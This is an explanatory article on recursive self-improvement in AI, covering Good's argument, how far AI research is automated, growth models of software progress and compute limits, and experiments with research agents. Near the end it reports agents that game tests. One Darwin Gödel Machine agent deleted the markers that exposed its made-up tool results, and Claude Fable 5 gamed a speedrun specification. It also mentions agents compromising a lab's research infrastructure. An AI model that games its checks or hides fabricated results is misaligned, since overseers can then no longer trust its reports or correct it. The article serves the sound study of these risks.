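# Recursive self-improvement in AI: how lab decisions and rivalry between states could shape an intelligence explosion

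## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The idea was theoretical for about half a century. It became a practical question in 2026 because, as the game theorist Vincent Conitzer explains in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the best systems can now program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently for long periods, which is much of what building an AI system takes. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, already work this way. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has been hiring for a Recursive Self-Improvement team. According to the job posting, *Research Engineer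 / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, the team's job is to build systems that speed up the company's research and eventually conduct it.

An intelligence explosion, which people fear and some hope for, is a period in which this loop drives AI progress much faster than human researchers could alone. It might end in superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The loop might instead stall, leaving AI that is somewhat better but of a familiar kind.

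### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He needed only a few sentences. Laid out as steps, with one that he left unstated, they run as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
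3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine is also a better designer, by enough to keep the process going.
5. So machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition and step 2 is hard to dispute. Step 3 nearly follows, because people built the first such machine and a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. But that yields only one better machine. Getting from there to an explosion requires step 4, which Good left out. He moved directly from step 3 to step 5, with only the word "unquestionably" to connect them.

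Later writers supplied the missing premise, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects their versions. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers called it the "proportionality thesis", meaning that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term recursive self-improvement, treated it as a question about what return a mind gets when it invests its effort in making better minds.

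The outcome depends heavily on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability grows more than a hundredfold after fifty generations. If good ideas get harder to find and the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Steps 1 to 3 could hold in both cases. Growth economists try to quantify step 4 by measuring the returns to research (r), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

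Step 3 also has a modern complication. Good pictured design as a matter of thinking, but today's models get much of their ability from compute, the processing power that labs use to train models, run them and test research ideas. A brilliant designer without extra chips may have less room for improvement than Good supposed.

Good expected that an ultraintelligent machine would, more probably than not, be built within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Shorter quotations leave out this condition, but Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) includes it. The modern worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, is that this condition may not be met.

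Self-improvement can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, so no program has to rewrite its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the "self" as purely structural. "Recursive" is the stricter condition, because it requires gains in one round to raise the ability to make gains in the next. A program that gets better at chess by playing itself doesn't meet this condition, because skill at chess does not help anyone design a chess program. Wen's survey of the technical work, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), finds that some existing systems do improve how they produce later updates, in limited settings, but it finds no proof yet of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

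### From assistant to successor

AI R&D automation means handing over research and engineering tasks to AI systems. It comes in degrees, which public argument often fails to distinguish. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks that frontier labs perform and rates each on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

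At the low end of that scale, AI assists researchers. A person directs the work, asks a model for a piece of code or a summary, and reviews the result. Labs have done this for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in a September 2026 Los Angeles Times report, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, that people used each generation of models to write code for the systems that produced the next one.

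At a higher level of automation, AI leads research under supervision. A person makes a high-level request, the system carries out most of the task, and the person corrects its course and approves the result. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development in this sense. The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern," a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research questions and need less supervision. OpenAI still describes it as working under human supervision, so it would not be fully autonomous.

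At the top of the scale, AI builds its successor without people. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. A figure such as 80% of code is therefore evidence of AI assisting people or working under supervision. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see such tool use as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see something more mundane.

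Supervised work can also become autonomous in practice without anyone deciding that it should. Conitzer gives the example of a judge who must rule on bail after an opaque program has labeled the defendant "high-risk." If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, a researcher may find it very hard to reject a superhuman system's argument that its next step is safe. The researcher would still formally approve the step, but that approval might provide little oversight.

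Full autonomy does not guarantee faster progress either. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose definitions Cunningham quotes, distinguishes the point when machines can just barely keep a field going without humans from the point when removing the humans would raise the field's output. A lab could reach the first point well before the second, and in between it would move faster by keeping its people.

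The labs do not share a definition. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. OpenAI treats it as a matter of degree, writing of "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI." Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each model from his company xAI "is built by the one before it," though he conceded that the process was not fully automated. One company can therefore deny that it has recursive self-improvement while another, doing similar research, says it is already under way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the labs' productivity. The broader, prosaic sense is more useful for asking whether progress will escape human oversight, because the speed-up could become large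 while people still do some of the work.

### How a lab builds a model

How far the loop can go depends on which parts of the work AI can take over. Epoch AI warns against dividing that work too neatly by training stage, since tasks such as writing experiment code recur at every stage. Still, following a model from idea to use shows where people do the work.

It starts with research ideas, such as a change to the model's architecture, a new source of data or a different training recipe. People still matter most at this stage. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what coding agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers in August 2026, and Anthropic reports that Claude remains well behind people at choosing goals. Dean Ball wrote early that year, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, that models often fail altogether at generating interesting hypotheses. That judgment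 is now somewhat dated, because Conitzer has since seen AI produce a new research idea in mechanism design, a branch of economic theory. A lab also may not need many brilliant ideas. Ball and Anthropic both describe most progress as a laborious series of small gains, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

Next, researchers test ideas in small experiments before committing a large run to them. Agents can write the code, launch the runs, compare hundreds of variants and plot the results, so the human labor in this step is easy to automate, but the experiments still require compute.

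The ideas that survive go into pretraining, the large run in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of data. This run sets most of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Computers already do the learning, while people prepare the data, write the software and watch for trouble. Agents can do much of that work. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the system. Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. The company would have expected the work to take two to three days.

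Conitzer tried a miniature version as an ordinary user. In a single prompt, he asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and it carried out every step without help. The resulting model was poor, which he attributes largely to its small scale. Compute was the bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits progress even when other inputs grow.

After pretraining, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful patterns more likely. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) links the recent gains in coding and mathematics to this method, because a computer can check the answers. AI can also write the tasks and grade those that have no checkable answer. But then a machine's signal replaces human judgment, and the model learns any errors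 in that signal. Salvaggio expects a fully closed loop to end in something like the feedback from a microphone in front of its own speaker. The comparison seems apt for open-ended research, but it is weaker for code, where tests outside the model can check the result.

Evaluation, in which the lab tests what the model can do and how it behaves, happens during and after training. Agents can write and run the tests, and can read far more of the results than any team of people could. But if the new model shares a flaw with the model that examines it, both may miss it.

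Improvement becomes recursive through internal deployment, in which a lab uses a model for its own work, often before or without public release. The new model then helps build the next one. Sarma and colleagues already treat this as a security problem, because research agents have insider-level access to a lab's code, data and models, and someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence later systems. People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a model.

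Speeding up most of these steps speeds up the whole process by a smaller factor. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole process is about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole process would be only five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because once Claude was producing far more code, human review of the code became the bottleneck.

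### Three loops at different speeds

Better AI can feed back into AI progress by way of software, chip design or the production of chips, and the delay differs greatly.

The software loop is the fastest because a lab can use a better algorithm or training method on chips it already owns, without waiting for new factories. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that this loop could unfold over months, in a world otherwise much like today's. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms and training methods, with little or no growth in hardware. They disagree about how strong the loop would be. Ball starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human-driven research lets a lab get about four times as much from the same compute each year.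 With ten times as many researchers, most of them automated, that yearly gain might grow tenfold. It might only double, or rise by a fifth, if people were already finding most of the possible improvements. Ball thinks the tenfold case is unlikely.

In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that do more computing for the same money or power. The design work might be quick, but a manufacturer still has to make and test the chips, and a lab has to install them, before anyone can train a model on them.

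Chip and factory production is slower still because construction takes years. In this loop, AI and eventually robots help build more chip plants, power stations and data centers. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI chips produced already doubles roughly every year, so a faster loop would have to beat a pace that is already high for an industry. In the long run, though, this loop can raise the limit on compute that constrains the other two.

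The difference in speed affects who can see what is happening. A software loop could run almost entirely inside a lab's own data centers, while a chip plant is hard to hide. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting on how much of the labs' research is now done by AI.

### Why choices matter

Each of these loops depends on a lab's decisions about how much compute its AI researchers get, which steps need a person's approval, and when a new model starts work inside the company. In the summer of 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Such decisions can slow a loop, but the compute they free can go to other work. When OpenAI restricted its strongest models again in August, other models used most of the compute this freed.

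Rivalry makes it harder for a lab to be cautious. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another when it reaches a progress multiplier of ten, meaning that AI help makes its progress ten times faster than it would otherwise be. If the other lab stays at the old pace, the leader will be thirty months ahead three months later. With the same multiplier, a six-week safety review would mean giving up more than a year of progress at the old pace. The lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, becomes far more valuable just when there is most reason to stop and check. This creates race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to move faster or spend less on safety for fear of being overtaken.

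Governments can slow AI development by demanding oversight or restricting chips, or speed it up by urging a domestic lab to move faster because a foreign one might win. Anthropic's essay says that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, but that one lab pausing alone would mostly change which lab leads. An agreement among several countries would have to deal with training runs, which are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Conitzer asks whether this rivalry is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead although all would be better off if none did, and reports that people who work on the problem dispute the comparison. Even if labs and states race, they will not produce an intelligence explosion if returns to research are low.

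Nobody has observed the full loop running, so the evidence is indirect. Economists build growth models of it, experimenters set AI agents to do research, labs publish measurements of their own work, and researchers survey experts about what they expect. Game theorists analyze the incentives to race. Other researchers write scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which are detailed stories of a possible future used to make assumptions explicit and test how they fit together. Some run tabletop exercises, which are facilitated role-plays where people act as decision-makers in an unfolding situation. Of these methods, only the exercises combine the technical loop with choices people make in real time. Since 2026, there have also been real decisions to compare them with.

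## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research effort turns into better technology across a whole economy. The model bears on the step Good left out, and researchers who study AI have since applied it to software. "Software" here means everything other than chips that improves AI, including algorithms, training data and the techniques labs apply after pretraining.

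### The growth equation

Let S be the level of software, measured so that when S doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Let E be research effort. With a change of letters, the version of Jones's equation in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* is:

(dS/dt)/S = c · E^λ · S^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of software, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well simultaneous effort adds up. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers can improve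 it.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as labs can hire. Now suppose that AI takes over all the research and that the lab's stock of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the lab run more AI researchers on those chips, so E rises in proportion to S. Replacing E with S, and absorbing the extra constant into c, gives:

(dS/dt)/S = c · S^(λ−β)

As software improves, its growth rate rises if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. This is the same r defined earlier. When λ is 1, solving the original equation shows that S^β grows in proportion to the total effort spent so far, so doubling that total produces 1/β doublings of software.

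Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, then take the following times:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.4 months | 25 months |
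| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 58 months | 214 months |

The same progress therefore takes two years with an r of 1.2 and almost eighteen with an r of 0.7. But after two doublings the two cases are less than two months apart, so a lab that had just automated its research could not easily tell from its own progress which path it was on.

For any r above 1, the equation also gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 14 months when r is 2 and 37 months when r is 1.2. No real process can do that, so the equation can at best describe the early part of the process, before growth reaches some limit that the equation omits.

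The value of λ affects the speed even when r stays the same. With r at 1.2, lowering λ from 1 to 0.3 increases the time for ten doublings from 25 months to 34.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet seen a lab with fully automated research, so estimates of r come from historical data. If software has grown at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if research effort doubles once in a year while software doubles 1.4 times, r is 1.4.

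Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made such estimates for several kinds of software in 2024. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes and estimate how many rating points each innovation adds. The researchers converted those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and measured effort by the number of tests. Epoch AI reports that they got an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

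For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the central estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The data were much thinner, with only one average rate of software progress per field to compare with the number of people publishing papers. Some of the data also measured the wrong kind of progress. Greater training efficiency reduces the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the equation depends on how many AI researchers a lab can run. Still, even the chess figure is far above the roughly 0.3 estimated for the US economy as a whole, so software research seems to have unusually high returns.

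At Forethought, a research organization, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used these estimates in 2025 to argue that a software intelligence explosion is plausible. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then tried to work out what r would be on the day a lab fully automated its research. They started from the computer vision figure and adjusted it step by step:

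| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Labs also improve models after pretraining, for example by fine-tuning and better prompting | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy discoveries that each larger generation of hardware used to open up | 1.7 |
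| Returns get worse as software matures between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

They give the final figure a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate at first. The width of the range is more informative than the midpoint, because every adjustment in the table is bigger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, and most are based on judgment. For instance, the factor of two for capability is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments that suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested 2.5.

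*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a critique from Epoch by Ho and Whitfill (2025), describes the problems with the data in more detail. Counting papers on language models misses ideas that came from other fields. The residual connections in today's language models, for example, owe much to work on computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies misses academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r. On the output side, researchers have only average growth rates and must assume that progress was steady, although the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

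They also doubt that the equation applies. Jones wrote it for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply them by orders of magnitude within a few years. With enough AI researchers, the equation predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments would still take time. It also treats making AI smarter as equivalent to running more copies of it, but a single much smarter model might contribute a great deal to research where a billion copies of a weak one might contribute nothing.

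Using paper counts, Ho and Whitfill nonetheless got a central estimate of r for language models well above 1. They then tried a measure based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Each year, OpenAI's compute spending had grown about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field had roughly tripled. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, puts r slightly below 1. But this calculation counts growth in compute as part of the research effort, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen with almost no such growth.

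### The compute bottleneck

Research effort combines labor, L, with compute for experiments, K. Economists often describe such a combination with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

E = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) sets the relative importance of compute, and σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, just as a second driver doesn't help if there is only one truck. When σ is high, a lab short of compute can make up for it with more thought.

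Suppose that σ is 0.5, that the two inputs have equal shares, and that each starts at 1. The formula simplifies to E = 2/(1/K + 1/L). If compute stays at 1 while labor rises tenfold, effective research rises only to 1.8. A hundred times the labor brings it to 1.98. Even unlimited AI labor only doubles it. The result is very different when σ is higher:

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
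|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's share must exceed 1, which is a stricter condition. If σ is below 1, effective research hits a ceiling, and an explosion can happen only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

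The estimate of σ is based on spending by four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper over that decade, while researchers' wages rose. A lab that can easily replace labor with compute should respond by buying much more compute per researcher. The labs did, and the estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labor good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. They supposed that researchers need experiments near the scale of the lab's largest models, rather than raw compute. Those models grew so fast that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of computation got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without more large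 experiments. The same 27 observations, one per company per year, therefore support opposite conclusions depending on the assumption.

The compute data are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates of σ could be off.

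The estimate near zero is hard to take literally. Since Whitfill and Wu assume a constant ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments in their data never grows. If labor were useless without more such experiments, effective research would have stayed flat for ten years, yet software kept improving rapidly. Davidson and Houlden argue that labs have not been able to run more near-frontier experiments than before, because frontier models grew along with the labs' compute. In their view, freezing compute would therefore slow research less than it seems. They also think experiments matter less for improvements made after pretraining, so they lower r only from 4 to 3 when compute stops growing.

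Ho and Whitfill take σ to be 1, as Davidson and Houlden do, but give labor only a third of the weight, which cuts r by two-thirds and leaves all their estimates below 1. Applying the same cut to Davidson and Houlden's table would lower r from 4 to 1.3, and then to 0.75 after the hardware adjustment. Much of the disagreement about whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion is therefore about how much a lab's research would slow if its compute stopped growing.

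Better researchers might also get more out of each chip by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu's equations include a term for how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs to large ones, but they hold it fixed. If AI could extrapolate better than people can, compute would be less of a constraint. Data on past spending can't settle how much compute would limit progress, so Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both.

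People could become a bottleneck in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, only some of which AI can do. Greater efficiency lets a lab run more AI on the tasks it has already automated. Greater capability reduces the share of tasks that still need a person, which eases the limit described by Amdahl's law.

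### Training time and physical ceilings

New software often improves an AI system only after the lab has trained a new model with it. If training takes three months, the feedback loop cannot repeat every week. Davidson and Houlden account for this by assuming that labs use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of improving the models. If the pace of progress would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six. When they reran their simulations with this adjustment, the results barely changed, partly because the adjustment also softens any later slowdown. This approach assumes that a lab can shorten its training runs as far as it needs to.

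Software must also reach some limit in how much intelligence it can extract from a fixed amount of computation. Davidson and Houlden use human learning as a reference point. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in thirty years of learning, and they suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28 to train. The human figure is ten thousand times smaller, a gap they widen to a range of two to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Human learning is also imperfect, because people live too briefly to take in much data, spend little of their time on their specialty, and have neurons that signal slowly. Allowing for these handicaps adds another four to ten orders of magnitude, for a total of six to sixteen.

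The distance to the ceiling is the most speculative number in their model. The largest comparable gain they can point to is about two orders of magnitude in three years. The ceiling slows progress well before software reaches it, because they assume that r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. With a ceiling eleven orders of magnitude away, their middle value, acceleration would end after a gain of slightly less than a hundredfold, though progress would continue at a declining rate.

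Parts of the software could reach their limits sooner. Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level code already running at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. If AI is good at optimizing such code but poor at inventing new model designs, progress comes in a spurt that ends when the parts AI cannot improve become the main constraint.

Some algorithms also improve results only in very large training runs. If most future discoveries are like that, a lab with a fixed stock of chips could accumulate ideas it can't use. The evidence so far suggests that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones. This difference might be inherent to algorithms, or it might result from what labs looked for, since they had little reason to search for methods suited to a fixed amount of compute when they expected to have more every year.

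### How much progress might fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden combined their estimates in a simulation, drawing thousands of random values from their ranges. They assume that AI could replace each researcher at a lab with 30 equally capable copies thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. They expect this to make software progress only about eight times faster, with a range from 2 to 32, because compute for experiments does not grow and parallel workers interfere with one another. After that, r and the ceiling determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

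They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. They also estimate a 40% chance that three years of progress would fit into four months. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

The initial speed-up may explain more of these results than r does. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so fitting three years of overall progress into one from software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. A steady sixfold speed-up would achieve that without feedback. Their range for the initial speed-up already gives a 60% chance of exceeding sixfold, and a 17% chance of exceeding the twentyfold needed to fit ten years of progress into one. Across the simulations, then, acceleration in some runs and slowdown in others roughly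 cancel out.

That makes the evidence for the initial speed-up important, but it is thin. When asked directly, five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. When interviewers asked them about each source of improvement separately, their average rose from about 5 to 14. Davidson and Houlden's simulation also leaves out human decisions, assuming that nobody pauses to understand a new system, check its safety or take legal advice. New chips after automation or a breakthrough that changes how AI works could speed up progress, but the simulation assumes neither happens.

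### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a more detailed model at the end of 2025. The model follows AI through three stages instead of starting from full automation. AI first automates coding, then research taste (the judgment of which experiments are worth running), and then drives an intelligence explosion. An important input is the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Forecasters enter their own values for the uncertain parameters and get their own dates.

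The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The dates changed partly because the group switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon measurements.

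Such a large shift in a single quarter suggests how sensitive the model is. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes one of its 33 parameters, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing this parameter can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The METR researcher thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value, and built an alternative model with 8 parameters that relies on more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up research.

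The simpler model is easier to check, but because it treats coding and research taste as one skill, METR presents it as a forecast only of when automation arrives, not of how fast progress would be afterwards. The AI Futures Model has enough detail to estimate that speed, but it depends on many more numbers that nobody has measured.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips from outside. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling training compute has historically raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. They also estimate that research inputs and software efficiency have both been tripling each year, which puts r at about 1 before adjusting for fixed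 compute. On those figures, the loop sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points of capability at least double a lab's research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared two Claude models released more than a year apart and 16 points apart on the index. At the start of that period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By the end, Anthropic staff estimated a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which is too weak.

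Twelve days later, the technology writer Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) puts the shortfall at five to ten times and illustrates it with a chart based on the same model. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman at some narrow tasks. But he argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, and that large gains on paper turn into small ones in practice. He also argues that labs need exponentially more resources just to keep up the present pace, and may eventually need better AI just to stop progress from slowing.

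The calculation can support a gap of that size. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains, the loop would be about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. It would be weaker still if other things besides engineers' time also limit research.

Other assumptions would put the loop above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software progress is threefold a year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. If research inputs still triple each year, that lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Their calculation also averages over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the loop would have reached even the 15% threshold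 by the end. They say that the effect appears to be growing and that they cannot rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Naam also argues that there are no signs of acceleration so far. That claim has held up less well, because data on pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest much faster progress this year. He did acknowledge that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

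The test is also narrower than the question of whether progress will be fast, because it excludes compute added from outside the loop. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Epoch's researchers doubted that software alone would be enough, but they thought accelerating growth looked likely if labs automated their research and added compute at the same time. Naam himself expects AI to advance incredibly quickly compared with almost any other technology. Even a loop too weak to sustain itself could give a lab several years' worth of progress in a single year before it faded.

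## Experiments that set AI agents to do AI research

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts on the day AI can replace every researcher at a lab. Experiments give some idea of how far away that day is. Most test AI agents, which are models that can run code and keep working through many steps, on tasks that are scored automatically, for example by how quickly a small model trains. Fewer give the agent an open question and ask experts to judge the answer. Randomized trials instead measure how AI affects programmers' speed. Researchers randomly choose which tasks the programmers do with AI and which they do without it, so a consistent difference in speed should come from the AI.

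### Tasks with an automatic score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, set the pattern for much of what followed. The user supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores it. Language models propose changes, the system runs and scores every new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The scores show whether a change helps, even if no one understands why. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. So AI improved the process that produces its successors, but only slightly, because the operation takes up a small part of a training run.

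Later that month, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI applied a similar search to the agent itself. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding program that gives the model its tools and instructions. In their Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrote their own scaffolds. The system tested each new version on programming problems and kept an archive, so that even a mediocre version could lead to better ones. The best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20% to 50%. An agent that programs better is also better at rewriting its scaffold, so this comes closer to recursion than a chess program that plays itself. But the language model never changed, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that parts of the search process stayed fixed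 too. When the researchers tried to stop agents from making up the results of tools they hadn't run, one version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that revealed the made-up results.

By 2026, anyone with a single AI chip could run a search like this. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains it briefly, and keeps the change if the model improves. According to the essay *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept 20, for a total gain of 11%. The essay contrasts such shallow improvements with deeper ones like Muon, a training method that human researchers introduced in October 2024. Muon alone cut the training time of a small model by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The two projects started from different code, so the percentages are only loosely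 comparable.

The Muon optimizer came out of a speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The company Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps. The agents started from a well-tuned method that needed 3,290 steps, with no information about better methods except that some existed. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the cases where agents beat a human baseline, but the latest claimed record was 2,600 steps, about a fifth lower than that baseline.

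Another test gave each model five attempts at an image-recognition speedrun. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 beat the existing record, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Fable 5 also gamed the specification, exploiting the wording of the rules in a way that went against their purpose.

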